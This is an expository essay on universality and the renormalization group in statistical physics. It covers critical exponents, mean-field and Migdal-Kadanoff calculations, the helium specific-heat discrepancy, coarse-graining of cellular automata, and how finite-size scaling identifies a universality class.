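# Universality and renormalization as grounds for predicting collective behaviour from few parameters

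## What it means for different systems to share one large-scale behaviour

In statistical physics, universality is the finding that systems made of different parts can follow the same quantitative laws at large scale near certain kinds of transition. Someone forecasting the behaviour of a large population of interacting units may then need only a few numbers about the population, and may be able to ignore most of what happens inside each unit. The idea grew out of work on fluids and magnets in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have since tried to extend it to flocks, voters, markets and, most recently, populations of AI agents.

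The oldest evidence concerns boiling. If one heats a liquid and its vapour together in a sealed vessel, the liquid thins, the vapour thickens, and at a temperature Tc the difference between them disappears. In 1945 the physical chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the two densities for several simple fluids, dividing every temperature and density by its value at that fluid's own critical point. The points fell on one curve. The lecture note *Law of corresponding states* gives its form near Tc:

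(liquid density − vapour density) / critical density ≈ 3.5 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3)

So at 1 per cent below Tc, the two densities differ by about three quarters of the critical density in any of these fluids. Similarly, a heated magnet loses its magnetization at a definite temperature. In magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the magnetization is proportional to a power of the distance below that temperature, and the power is the same as for the density difference. Its modern value is about 0.326, a little under Guggenheim's one third. This agreement needs explaining because the forces between argon atoms are very different from those that align the atoms of a magnet.

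### The Ising model and the basic terms

Physicists usually introduce the subject with the Ising model, a simplified model that keeps only what fluids and magnets share. Units sit on the points of a lattice, and each has a state S of +1 or −1. Rychkov (2020), in *3D Ising Model*, writes the energy on a cubic lattice as H = −Σ SxSy, where the sum runs over pairs of nearest neighbours. Agreement between neighbours lowers the energy, so they tend to agree, and the temperature T sets how often they don't. The model describes a magnet if +1 and −1 stand for "up" and "down", and a crude fluid if they stand for "molecule here" and "empty".

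The *micro-rule* is the rule a single unit follows to update its state. In one common simulation of the Ising model, the computer picks a unit, adds up its neighbours' states to get a sum s, and sets the unit to +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2s/T)) and otherwise to −1. The average state of all units, m, is an *order parameter*, a number that describes the whole population and is zero in the disordered state and nonzero in the ordered one. For a fluid, the order parameter is the density minus its critical value. Temperature is the *control parameter* here, the quantity an experimenter varies to move the system between disorder and order.

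A transition is *continuous* if the order parameter shrinks to zero without a jump, and *discontinuous* if it jumps, as density does when water boils in an open pan. The *critical point* is the value of the control parameter at which a continuous transition occurs. It is special because of the *correlation length*, the distance over which the states of units remain statistically linked. This length is a few lattice spacings far from the critical point, but it grows closer to that point until it spans the whole system, and patches of units in the same state appear at every size.

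Many quantities follow power laws near a critical point, and the powers are the *critical exponents*. The order parameter vanishes as (Tc − T)^β, and the correlation length diverges as |T − Tc|^(−ν). At the critical point, in three dimensions, the correlation between two units a distance r apart falls off as 1/r^(1+η). A *universality class* is the set of systems that share these exponents despite having different microscopic rules. They also share *scaling functions*, the curves that result from rescaling the axes for each system.

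Rychkov sets some representative measurements beside the theoretical values:

| System (year of measurement) | ν | η |
|---|---|---|
| Binary fluid (1989) | 0.628 ± 0.008 | 0.0300 ± 0.0015 |
| Binary fluid (2009) | 0.629 ± 0.003 | 0.032 ± 0.013 |
| Binary mixture (1994) | 0.623 ± 0.013 | 0.039 ± 0.004 |
| Liquid and vapour (2000 for ν, 1998 for η) | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.042 ± 0.006 |
| Uniaxial antiferromagnet (1987) | 0.64 ± 0.01 | |
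| Theory, three-dimensional Ising class | 0.629971 | 0.036298 |

The values of ν agree to within a few per cent across very different substances, but the overall fit is looser than the error bars suggest. The 1989 value of η lies about four of its own error bars below theory, and *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two liquid-vapour measurements of β, 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002, that are inconsistent with each other. The second is nearer to 0.349, the exponent for magnets whose atoms can point anywhere in a plane, than to the Ising value. The paper concludes that the results "substantially agree", which seems fair. But the case for putting fluids and uniaxial magnets in one class rests on several exponents and a shared symmetry, and no single measured exponent would be enough to establish it.

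### A prediction from one parameter

The Ising model in three dimensions has no known exact solution. A cruder version takes a few lines. Suppose that each unit responds to the average of the whole population instead of to its own neighbours. This is a *mean-field description*, and it ignores correlations between units. Let b, the majority force, measure how steeply the chance of adopting a state rises with that state's current majority. A unit then takes the state +1 with probability

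p = 1/(1 + e^(−2bm))

and its average state is p − (1 − p), which equals tanh(bm). In a steady state that average must equal the m that produced it, so

m = tanh(bm).

(On a lattice where each unit has z neighbours, b corresponds to z/T.)

An even split, m = 0, always solves this equation. Whether there are other solutions depends on b, the slope of the right-hand side at zero. For positive m the tanh curve bends downwards, so if b is 1 or less, the curve stays below the straight line m and the even split is the only solution. If b exceeds 1, the curve first rises above the line, then flattens towards 1, so it must cross the line once. By symmetry there is a mirror solution at −m. The even split is still a solution, but it is unstable. With b = 1.5, a chance majority of 0.01 grows to 0.015 after every unit has updated once, then to about 0.022, and keeps growing until it settles at 0.86.

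Order therefore appears only for b above 1, and it grows quickly as b rises. At b = 1.1 the solution is m ≈ 0.50, which means 75 per cent of units are in one state and 25 per cent in the other. At b = 1.5 the split is 93 to 7.

Just above the threshold one can find m by hand. Rewriting the equation as artanh(m) = bm and expanding the left side for small m gives m + m³/3 ≈ bm, and hence

m ≈ √(3(b − 1)).

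At b = 1.01 this formula gives 0.173, close to the exact value of 0.172. At b = 1.1 it gives 0.55 instead of 0.50, and at b = 1.5 it gives 1.22, which is impossible. The mean-field exponent is thus β = 1/2, and like any critical exponent, it describes behaviour only near the critical point.

The same square root appears in van der Waals's equation for fluids. In the reduced units that Guggenheim used, the equation is (p + 3/V²)(3V − 1) = 8T, which has no constants specific to a substance. It therefore explains why different fluids fall on one curve, but it gets the shape of the curve wrong. Near the critical point, it gives a density difference of 4 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/2). At 1 per cent below Tc that is 0.40, whereas the value for Guggenheim's fluids is 0.75.

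Both theories treat each part as responding to an average. This neglects correlations, so the error is largest where the correlation length grows without limit. The error also depends on dimension. The true Ising value of β is 1/8 in two dimensions, about 0.326 in three, and 1/2 in any dimension above four. In one dimension the mean-field description fails, since it predicts a transition that the Ising model does not have. But if every unit does respond to the population average, as when all agents see the same running tally, then neglecting correlations introduces negligible error in a large population and the square root is correct.

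### What a class fixes and what it leaves to detail

Suppose now that all units also hold a *shared bias* h, a preference that does not depend on what the others do and that plays the part of an external magnetic field. The equation becomes m = tanh(bm + h), and near the threshold the same expansion gives

h ≈ m³/3 − (b − 1)m.

Measuring the majority m in units of √(b − 1) and the bias h in units of (b − 1)^(3/2) removes b from the equation. Every population just above threshold then follows the same curve, x = y³/3 − y, where y is the rescaled majority and x is the rescaled bias. This curve is a scaling function of the mean-field class. The three-dimensional Ising class has a different scaling function, and its rescaling uses different powers.

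A class also fixes certain *amplitude ratios*, such as the ratio of the susceptibilities on the two sides of the threshold, even though each susceptibility alone depends on the substance. The susceptibility is the response of m to a very small bias. The mean-field equation gives 1/(1 − b) below the threshold and 1/(2(b − 1)) above it, so at equal distances from the threshold the disordered population responds twice as strongly as the ordered one. For the three-dimensional Ising class, the calculations in *Precise determination of critical exponents and equation of state by field* put this ratio between about 4.7 and 4.9, and the corresponding ratio for the specific heat between 0.52 and 0.56.

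A universality class does not determine some of the things a forecaster would probably ask about first, such as where the critical point lies. Water and argon both belong to the Ising class, but water reaches its critical point at about 647 K and argon at about 151 K. In the Ising model itself, the mean-field threshold b = 1 corresponds to T = 6 on a cubic lattice, while simulations put the transition near 4.5. Rychkov's example of a non-universal quantity is the constant that sets the overall strength of correlations between distant units. Adding interactions between next-nearest neighbours changes this constant but not the class.

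The pace of events also depends largely on microscopic details. Two systems with identical exponents for m and the correlation length can slow down at different rates as they approach the critical point, depending for instance on whether the micro-rule lets a unit flip or only lets units change places. The duration of a single update depends only on the units. The class also does not determine which of two symmetric outcomes occurs. The equation for b = 1.5 allows both 0.86 and −0.86, and an early chance event or a slight shared bias determines which one the system reaches.

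Systems can share large-scale behaviour near a critical point despite seemingly important differences in detail. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* describes a correspondence between magnets and fluids, in which the field corresponds to the chemical potential and the magnetization to the density, each measured from its critical value. The correspondence is exact for a lattice model of a fluid, which has perfect symmetry between occupied and empty sites. Real fluids lack this symmetry. In Guggenheim's data, the average of the liquid and vapour densities, relative to the critical density, varies as 1 + ¾(1 − T/Tc), whereas perfect symmetry would keep it at 1. But at 1 per cent below Tc this deviation is less than 0.01, compared with a density gap of 0.75, and it shrinks faster than the gap as the temperature rises towards Tc. The renormalization group, a procedure of repeated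 coarse-graining, explains why such differences matter less near the critical point.

Theorists can now compute the exponents from a few assumptions. The conformal bootstrap, which produced the last row of the table above, starts from conditions that correlations at a critical point must satisfy if they keep their form under changes of scale and other angle-preserving transformations. It uses no lattice or micro-rule. For the Ising class, Rychkov adds that space has three dimensions, that the two states are symmetric, and that there are exactly two independent ways to push the system off its critical point, one that respects the symmetry (such as changing the temperature) and one that breaks it (applying a field). He infers the number two from experiment, since reaching a fluid's critical point requires tuning both pressure and temperature. These assumptions confine ν and η to a tiny range,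 and β follows as ν(1 + η)/2, or 0.3264. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) narrowed the range further. Rychkov acknowledges that nobody had proved that the lattice model satisfies the assumptions at its critical point.

### Universality as a short cut past simulation

Many people who study complex systems start out expecting the opposite, that one can learn what a population will do only by letting it run. The philosopher Mark Bedau made this idea precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale state *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the micro-rule and the system's external conditions "but only by simulation", meaning by working through the rule step by step.

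His main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable arrangement within a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run it. Conway proved that patterns in Life can act as a universal computer, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the activity ever settles. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

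The definition of weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Bedau therefore concludes, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, that a property with a "short-cut" derivation is not weakly emergent. The equation m = tanh(bm) is such a short cut, because one can use it to find that a million units will settle at a majority of 0.86 without simulating them. If universality applies, it extends this exception to systems that no one can solve directly, because one can identify a system's class and take the exponents from the simplest member. This works only for universal quantities. The state of a given unit at a given moment, like the debris of the R pentomino, can still be found only by simulation.

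Life also shows that micro-rules can matter. Bedau alters the rule so that birth and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, and every starting pattern collapses into a few static or blinking remnants. When both require exactly two, a chaotic mixture spreads over the grid from almost any start. Conway's own rule is very close to these but has no typical outcome. Insensitivity to the micro-rule is a property of particular systems near particular transitions, and researchers have to establish it case by case.

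Bedau's definition is stricter than a forecaster needs. He does not count a regularity learned by watching many runs as a derivation, so the spreading chaos remains weakly emergent even though anyone can now predict it. By that standard, a fluid whose class physicists know only from measured exponents is not yet an exception. Wilson (2013), whose objection *Strengthening Weak Emergence* takes up, holds that the notion describes limits on knowledge and not a feature of the world. Either way, a regularity that holds across many micro-rules is useful for prediction, and a simulation can obscure it. In Bedau's example, a road jams once the density of cars passes a critical level, whichever cars are on it, and a complete history of every car would leave that fact out.

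## How the renormalization group discards microscopic detail

The renormalization group explains why many micro-rules lead to the same large-scale behaviour near a critical point. It is a procedure that tracks how a system's parameters change with the scale of observation. Leo Kadanoff had the central idea in 1966. Near a critical point the correlation length covers many units, so the units in a small block mostly agree, and the block behaves much like a single unit. Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a method of calculation in 1971 and won the Nobel Prize for it in 1982.

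1. Group the units into blocks, for example pairs on a line or squares of four on a grid.
2. Replace each block by one new unit. Its state may be the majority in the block, or simply the state of one chosen member.
3. Rescale distances by the width of a block, so that the new units are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Find the interaction between new units that reproduces the statistics of the old system at this coarser scale, and read off its parameters.
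5. Repeat with the new parameters.

The new units usually interact in ways the old ones did not, although Kadanoff assumed that only the strength of the interaction changes. Blocks may also influence more distant blocks, or interact in groups of four, and Wilson's method tracks every kind of interaction that appears. A system then corresponds to a point in a space of possible interactions, and each round moves the point. Physicists call this movement the *flow*.

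### A chain that never orders

One can carry out a round exactly for a line of Ising units. Let K be the strength of the agreement between neighbours divided by the temperature, so K = 1/T in the units used earlier. An agreeing pair has weight e^K, a disagreeing pair has weight e^(−K), and the probability of a configuration is proportional to the product of these weights.

Take blocks of two and keep one unit from each. To remove the unit between S1 and S3, add up the weights for its two possible states. If S1 and S3 agree, the middle unit agrees with both or with neither, so the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they differ, it agrees with exactly one of them in either state, and the total is 2. A direct link of strength K′ between S1 and S3 gives the same ratio of weights if

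e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2, or equivalently tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

Each round squares tanh K, which is below 1 for any finite K, so the coupling shrinks. Starting from K = 1, successive rounds reduce K to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At large enough scales, the chain looks like a set of independent units however strong the original coupling, so the one-dimensional Ising model has no transition. Stronger coupling only lengthens the stretches of units that agree, with the correlation length rising from about 4 units at K = 1 to about 200 at K = 3.

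### A transition in two dimensions

On a square lattice the same trick fails, because removing units creates links between more distant units and the list of parameters keeps growing. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a crude way round this in the mid-1970s. Before removing any units, they shifted half of the links sideways onto their neighbours, so that the remaining links had strength 2K. The units still to be removed then sit in the middle of two-link chains, and the formula for the chain applies with 2K in place of K:

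K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K.

Now the outcome depends on the starting value.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, starting at 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| K, starting at 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.380 | 0.437 |

The values in the upper row keep falling toward zero, which means disorder, and those in the lower row grow without limit, which means order. K* ≈ 0.305 lies between them and is a *fixed point*, a value that the procedure leaves unchanged. Each round halves the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings, but at a fixed point the length must also stay the same, so it must be zero or infinite. At K* it is infinite, which makes K* the critical point.

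The recursion also gives an exponent. Its slope at K* is 1.68, so a small distance from K* grows by a factor of 1.68 each round while the correlation length halves. If the correlation length diverges as |K − K*|^(−ν), then 1.68^ν = 2 and ν ≈ 1.34. The exact values are 0.441 for the critical point and 1 for ν, so the approximation is poor, though the mean-field values of 0.25 and ½ are worse.

The exponent depends only on the slope at the fixed point, not on the starting value of K. A parameter whose effect grows with each round, like the distance K − K*, is called *relevant*. The shared bias is also relevant, and an Ising system has only these two relevant parameters.

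An *irrelevant* parameter is one whose effect shrinks over successive rounds. Suppose that the links along each line alternate in strength between K + d and K − d, in step with the neighbouring lines. The first round then gives tanh K′ = tanh(2K + 2d) × tanh(2K − 2d). Every new link has the same strength, so d is no longer a separate parameter. The alternation still changes the critical value of K, which rises from 0.305 to 0.328 when d = 0.1. But later rounds follow the same recursion past the same fixed point as when d = 0, so ν is still 1.34.

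Most irrelevant parameters take longer to fade. *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (Hasenbusch, 2025) quotes an exponent of 0.83 for the slowest one in the three-dimensional Ising class. Each doubling of scale reduces that parameter's effect to 56 per cent of its previous value, while the distance from the critical temperature roughly triples. After three doublings 18 per cent of the irrelevant effect remains, and after ten doublings 0.3 per cent. A system may therefore be too small to show which universality class it belongs to.

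### The bell curve as a fixed point

The central limit theorem is an everyday example of this loss of microscopic detail. In *Information loss under coarse-graining*, Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017) show this for a particle that moves by independent random steps. They coarse-grain by looking at the particle only after every n steps, and rescale by dividing distances by √n. The average step then grows as √n, so it is relevant, and a slight drift eventually dominates the motion. The variance stays the same, which makes it *marginal*. The parameter for lopsidedness shrinks as 1/√n, the next one as 1/n, and the rest faster still.

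The sum of many random steps therefore approaches a bell curve whatever the shape of a single step's distribution. The waiting time for a radioactive decay is strongly lopsided, with a skewness of 2, but the total of 100 such waits has a skewness of only 0.2. Raju and colleagues require the variance of a step to be finite, since otherwise the sum can flow to a different limit. They also restate the flow in terms of information. As observations become coarser, they still reveal the relevant parameters but reveal less and less about the irrelevant ones.

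### What determines a class

A universality class consists of all systems that flow to the same fixed point when tuned to their critical points. Calculation and experiment suggest that only a few features determine that fixed point: the dimension of space, the symmetry of the order parameter, the range of the interaction, any conservation laws, and whether the system is in equilibrium.

The universality class does not depend on how the units are arranged. In the XY class, each unit is an arrow that can point anywhere in a plane. Most simulations place the arrows on a cubic lattice, where each has six neighbours. *Monte Carlo Study of the Phase Transition of the XY Model* (2026) instead used a diamond lattice, where each has four, and found that the data still followed the three-dimensional XY class.

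Dimension matters, but a system's apparent dimension can depend on the scale at which it is observed. *Crossover and Critical Behavior in the Layered XY Model* (2026) varied the coupling between stacked layers of arrows. The estimates of ν matched the three-dimensional value until this coupling fell to about a hundredth of the coupling within a layer. Below that they began to drift, although the overall fits still favoured the three-dimensional class. Very weakly coupled layers look two-dimensional until the correlation length is large enough for the coupling between them to affect the behaviour.

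A weak bias towards certain directions breaks the arrows' rotational symmetry, and whether it matters at large scales depends on how many evenly spaced directions it favours. According to the values that Hasenbusch collects, a weak threefold bias grows by a factor of about 1.9 with each doubling of scale, so it takes the system away from the XY fixed point. A fourfold bias shrinks by about 7 per cent per doubling, and an eightfold one almost vanishes in a single doubling. Arrows that can point in only 12 directions therefore have the same exponents as arrows that can point anywhere, and Hasenbusch uses such models because they take less computation to simulate.

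"Irrelevant" describes only small changes, and a large change in the same direction may lead to another fixed point. A weak fourfold preference fades, for example, but if arrows can point in only four directions, the model is equivalent to two separate Ising models and has Ising exponents. A detail that is irrelevant at the critical point may also matter away from it. In the ordered state of a large system, the average arrow settles on one of the q preferred directions, so forecasting that direction requires knowing about the preference.

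The range of interaction matters if influence falls off slowly enough with distance. Conservation laws mainly affect how fast the system changes. In a three-dimensional Ising system, doubling the correlation length makes relaxation about four times slower if units can flip freely, and about sixteen times slower if they can only swap places, which conserves the total magnetization.

### Systems out of equilibrium

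A system in equilibrium obeys *detailed balance*, meaning that over a long time every change from one state to another happens as often as its reverse. A system can be steady without detailed balance. For example, a system that cycles through three states in a fixed order, spending a third of its time in each, changes from the first state to the second but never from the second to the first.

With detailed balance, the probability of a configuration depends only on its energy. Any update rule that preserves these probabilities, including the Ising rule given earlier, gives the same static exponents. Changes that do not preserve them may alter the universality class. *Stability of universal properties against perturbations of the Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) tested perturbed versions of the rule used to simulate an XY system. One version gave results clearly outside the XY class, and its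 estimate of ν rose from about 0.7 to about 0.9 as smaller lattices were dropped from the analysis. This altered rule must therefore have stopped sampling the equilibrium distribution.

The best-known class without detailed balance is *directed percolation*. Each unit on a grid is either active or inactive. An active unit can activate its neighbours or fall inactive, as in a simple contagion, but an inactive unit never becomes active by itself. The system can therefore enter the state in which every unit is inactive but can't leave it. Such a state is called *absorbing*, and it breaks detailed balance. The order parameter is the fraction of active units, and the control parameter is the rate of spreading. In two dimensions this fraction vanishes with an exponent β of about 0.58, compared with 1/8 for the Ising class. Correlations in space and in time also have separate exponents.

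In the early 1980s Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured that most continuous transitions into a single absorbing state belong to this class. The class had no clear experimental example for a long time, until Takeuchi and colleagues reported one in *Directed percolation criticality in turbulent liquid crystals* (2007). They applied a voltage to a liquid crystal and studied the transition between two kinds of turbulence, one of them full of defects. Patches of the defect-filled turbulence spread into the other kind or die out, much like activity on the grid.

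The full account, *Experimental realization of directed percolation criticality in turbulent liquid crystals* (2009), reports 12 exponents, 5 scaling functions and 8 relations between exponents, all in agreement with directed percolation. The experimenters also used a laser pulse to create single patches of turbulence, and confirmed a symmetry that theory predicts between two quite different experiments: the chance that a single patch survives for a given time decays in the same way as the active area does when the turbulence starts out everywhere. The match to the model is not perfect, because defects have a tiny chance of forming spontaneously, so the calm state is not strictly absorbing.

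### The helium test

Liquid helium provides the most precise comparison between theory and experiment, and the two disagree slightly. At about 2.17 K, helium-4 becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Its order parameter has a size and a phase, like an arrow in a plane, so the transition should belong to the three-dimensional XY class. The symmetry under rotation of this arrow is exact in helium, unlike the symmetry between liquid and vapour.

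Close to the transition, the specific heat varies as |t|^(−α) plus a constant and some corrections, where t is the fractional distance from the transition temperature. Theory predicts that α = 2 − 3ν, where ν is the correlation length exponent. Since ν is close to 2/3, α is close to zero, and any error in ν produces an error three times as large in α.

On Earth the weight of the liquid makes the pressure vary with depth, which smears the transition over about 1.3 millionths of a degree per centimetre. The Space Shuttle *Columbia* therefore carried a sample into orbit in 1992. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues applied small pulses of heat and measured the resulting rise in temperature, down to 2 billionths of a degree from the transition (*Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity*, 2003). They corrected for heating by cosmic rays and for traces of gas in the instrument. Their final value was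 α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003.

Theoretical estimates then became more precise than the experiment. In *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019), Chester, Landry and colleagues applied the conformal bootstrap to the XY class and obtained rigorous error bars, given assumptions about symmetry and the number of relevant parameters. Hasenbusch obtained nearly the same value using Monte Carlo simulation, which samples configurations at random, on lattices up to 200 units a side.

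| Method | ν | α |
|---|---|---|
| Helium in orbit (Lipa and colleagues) | 0.6709 ± 0.0001 | −0.0127 ± 0.0003 |
| Conformal bootstrap (Chester and colleagues) | 0.67175 ± 0.00010 | −0.0153 ± 0.0003 |
| Monte Carlo (Hasenbusch) | 0.67172 ± 0.00002 | −0.0152 ± 0.0001 |
| Expansion from Wilson's theory, as listed by Hasenbusch | 0.6708 ± 0.0004 | −0.0123 ± 0.0011 |

The experimental value differs from the bootstrap and Monte Carlo values by about eight times the experiment's quoted error. Rychkov (2020) points out in *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly* that the renormalization group had been unable to resolve this disagreement, and the later value in the last row is too imprecise to do so.

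The fault probably lies in the experimental analysis, because the bootstrap and the simulations agree despite using unrelated methods, and the experimental value depends on how one fits the curve. An earlier analysis of the same flight gave α = −0.0105 ± 0.0004, so reanalysis moved the result by 0.0022, nearly as much as the remaining gap of 0.0025. Changing one correction term in the later fit moved α a further 0.0006, twice the quoted error, again towards theory. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) calls the controversy resolved. Hasenbusch sees little doubt about the theoretical value and would like someone to reanalyse the data or repeat the experiment, but nobody has yet identified the error.

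For most purposes, the size of the disagreement matters more than its cause. The two values of ν differ by about 0.1 per cent, even though the theoretical one was calculated without any information about helium atoms.

### Coarse-graining rules that seem to need simulation

The procedure described so far relies on a critical point and, outside the simplest cases, on approximation. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried exact coarse-graining on systems with no critical point. They studied the 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is black or white and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Stephen Wolfram had argued that many such rules are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no way of learning what they do is substantially faster than running them, which is close to Bedau's "only by simulation".

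*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) first reported a method that starts by grouping the cells of a cellular automaton into blocks of N. Running the original rule for N steps on every possible row of 3N cells gives an exact rule for blocks. This rule loses no information, but it is no simpler than the original because each block has 2^N possible states. The method then merges some of these states, for example by calling a two-cell block black if both cells are black and white otherwise. The merger is valid only if the present merged states alone determine the next one. If so, coarse-graining the starting row and running the simpler rule always gives the same result as running the full rule and coarse-graining the final row.

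Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all mergers into two states for blocks of up to four cells, and searched for milder mergers that kept more states. They found valid coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspect that more computing power would let them coarse-grain these rules too.

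Rule 146, which produces a pattern that looks random, is their clearest success. If one groups its cells in threes and counts a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which solid black regions shrink at a constant rate. But the coarse rule predicts only how solid regions shrink, not the random texture around them. Changing a detail that it ignores can alter a growing area of the original pattern without changing the coarse pattern at all.

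The result is weaker for rule 110, the only elementary rule that anyone has proved irreducible. The sequence 01010 can occur in its starting row but never afterwards. If we count a block of five cells as black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, the coarse rule turns every block white after one step. This prediction about an irreducible system is valid but nearly useless. Merging fewer states keeps all the long-run behaviour of rule 110, but also its complexity. With blocks of six cells, 63 of the 64 states remain.

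In a more useful case, Israeli and Goldenfeld took a 14-state cellular automaton that can simulate any other, chose convenient values for the unspecified entries in its rule table, and reduced it to a four-state rule in which nothing changes. The reduced version tracks three kinds of permanent structure and omits the rest. They also coarse-grained rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic, into empty road, free flow and jams.

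They also argue that almost every cellular automaton has a valid coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The evidence is numerical, and part of it counts coarse-grainings as trivial as the one for rule 110. Their results do show that an automaton can be irreducible in detail and still have a simple description of some large-scale feature. That feature may not be one a forecaster cares about, and for most of these rules the search had no way to target features that are.

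### Explanation or redescription

Philosophers disagree about what the renormalization group explains. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice ask how a model as unrealistic as a lattice of two-state units can explain anything about a real fluid. They argue that it does so through a demonstration that the details on which the two differ are irrelevant. The renormalization group provides this demonstration by showing that the model and the fluid flow to the same fixed point. The usual answer is that the model and the fluid share the important features, but Batterman and Rice think this leaves out the main point, which is why those features suffice and why all the differences are harmless.

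Marc Lange replied in 2015 that membership in a universality class is symmetrical. If sharing a fixed point lets the lattice model explain the fluid, the fluid should equally explain the lattice model, which seems wrong. He also argued that belonging to the same class is itself a common feature, so the new account may reduce to the one it was meant to replace.

Batterman and Rice can answer the first objection that the flow explains both systems and the model is only easier to calculate. The second is harder to dismiss, because a renormalization calculation in effect produces a list of shared features, such as dimension and symmetry. But the calculation determines which features belong on the list. Nobody could have told from inspection that a weak threefold preference changes the XY class and a weak fivefold one does not. In practice physicists rely on both the shared features and the calculations.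 No one has followed the flow from the forces between helium atoms to the XY fixed point. Physicists assign helium to the class because of its symmetry and dimension, trust those features because of calculations on simpler models, and then measure the exponents to check the assignment.

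## Identifying a universality class from simulations of limited size

Critical exponents describe an infinite system, but every simulation has a finite number of units. In a finite Ising system, the average of any quantity comes from a sum over finitely many configurations, and each term changes smoothly with temperature. The average therefore also changes smoothly and cannot diverge or vanish abruptly. The susceptibility has a rounded peak at a temperature slightly away from Tc, and the majority of spins pointing one way shrinks gradually as the temperature rises.

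The exponents can still be recovered from how the peak changes with size. On a lattice L units wide, the edges matter little while the correlation length is much shorter than L. Nearer to Tc the correlation length would exceed L, and the lattice cuts it off. The outcome depends on the ratio of L to the correlation length, and because that length grows as |T − Tc|^(−ν), the ratio depends only on (T − Tc)L^(1/ν). This gives the law of *finite-size scaling*:

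χ = L^(γ/ν) f((T − Tc) L^(1/ν)).

Here χ is the susceptibility, which one can measure from the fluctuations of the average state m as N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²)/T, where N is the number of units and the angle brackets mean an average over the run. In an infinite system, χ diverges as |T − Tc|^(−γ). The scaling function f is the same for every L, so the peak in χ grows as L^(γ/ν) and its distance from Tc shrinks as L^(−1/ν).

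A social network has no width, so *Interplay of choice and topology in percolation on mediation-driven attachment networks* (2025) uses the number of nodes N in place of L. If every unit responds to the population average, the peak grows as √N.

### The procedure

1. Simulate several sizes at many values of the control parameter near the suspected transition, and discard the start of each run.
2. For each size, plot the *Binder cumulant*, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), and find where the curves cross. This point estimates Tc.
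3. Plot the height of the susceptibility peak against L on logarithmic axes. The slope is γ/ν. The steepness of U at the crossing grows as L^(1/ν), which gives ν.
4. Plot χ/L^(γ/ν) against (T − Tc)L^(1/ν). With the right values, the curves for all sizes fall onto one curve, which is called *data collapse*.
5. Measure how far the curves still differ, compared with the statistical errors.
6. Predict the curve for a size that played no part in the fit, and compare.

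The Binder cumulant works because it is a ratio in which any power of L cancels. In a large disordered system m follows a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. In a large ordered system m stays close to one of two opposite values, so U is 2/3. At Tc, U has the same value for every size, apart from small corrections, so one can find the critical point without knowing any exponent. *Critical Binder cumulant and universality* (2013) shows that this value also depends on the lattice's shape and boundary conditions, although physicists originally believed it was enough to identify a class. Comparisons are therefore valid only between systems that match in both.

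### How much precision is enough

Percolation is a useful class to compare with the Ising class. In ordinary (undirected) percolation, each link of a lattice is open with probability p, and above a critical p a connected cluster spans the lattice. The average size of the finite clusters corresponds to the susceptibility. In two dimensions, the candidates compare as follows.

| Case | γ/ν | Growth of peak when L doubles | Growth when L rises 16-fold |
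|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit responds to the average (N = L²) | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Ising | 1.75 | 3.36 | 128 |
| Percolation | 43/24 ≈ 1.79 | 3.46 | 144 |
| Fluctuations scale with volume | 2 | 4 | 256 |

The last row applies whenever the variance of m stays the same as the population grows. This happens if the population keeps jumping between two distinct states, as it can at a discontinuous transition, or if an outside influence makes all units fluctuate together. A factor near 4 may therefore mean there is no critical point.

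When the system size doubles, the peak grows by a factor only 3 per cent larger for percolation than for the Ising class. If each peak has an error of 1 per cent, the ratio of two peaks has an error of 1.4 per cent, so a single doubling separates the classes by about two standard errors. Over a 16-fold range of sizes the difference grows to 12 per cent, and the same precision is more than enough. These estimates assume that the scaling law holds exactly. If a small-size effect raises the percolation peak by 6 per cent at size L and by 3 per cent at 2L, the ratio falls from 3.46 to 3.36, which is the Ising value, and longer runs at these sizes will not correct it.

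Something close to this happened in *Neural Network Approach to Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena*. Yoneda and Harada (2022) simulated two-dimensional percolation at L = 64, 128 and 256, with 1,000 trials per point. Their fit gave γ/ν = 1.763, which is nearer to the Ising value than to the percolation value. But the exact values of 1/ν are 0.75 for percolation and 1 for Ising, so their estimate of 0.754 clearly distinguished the two.

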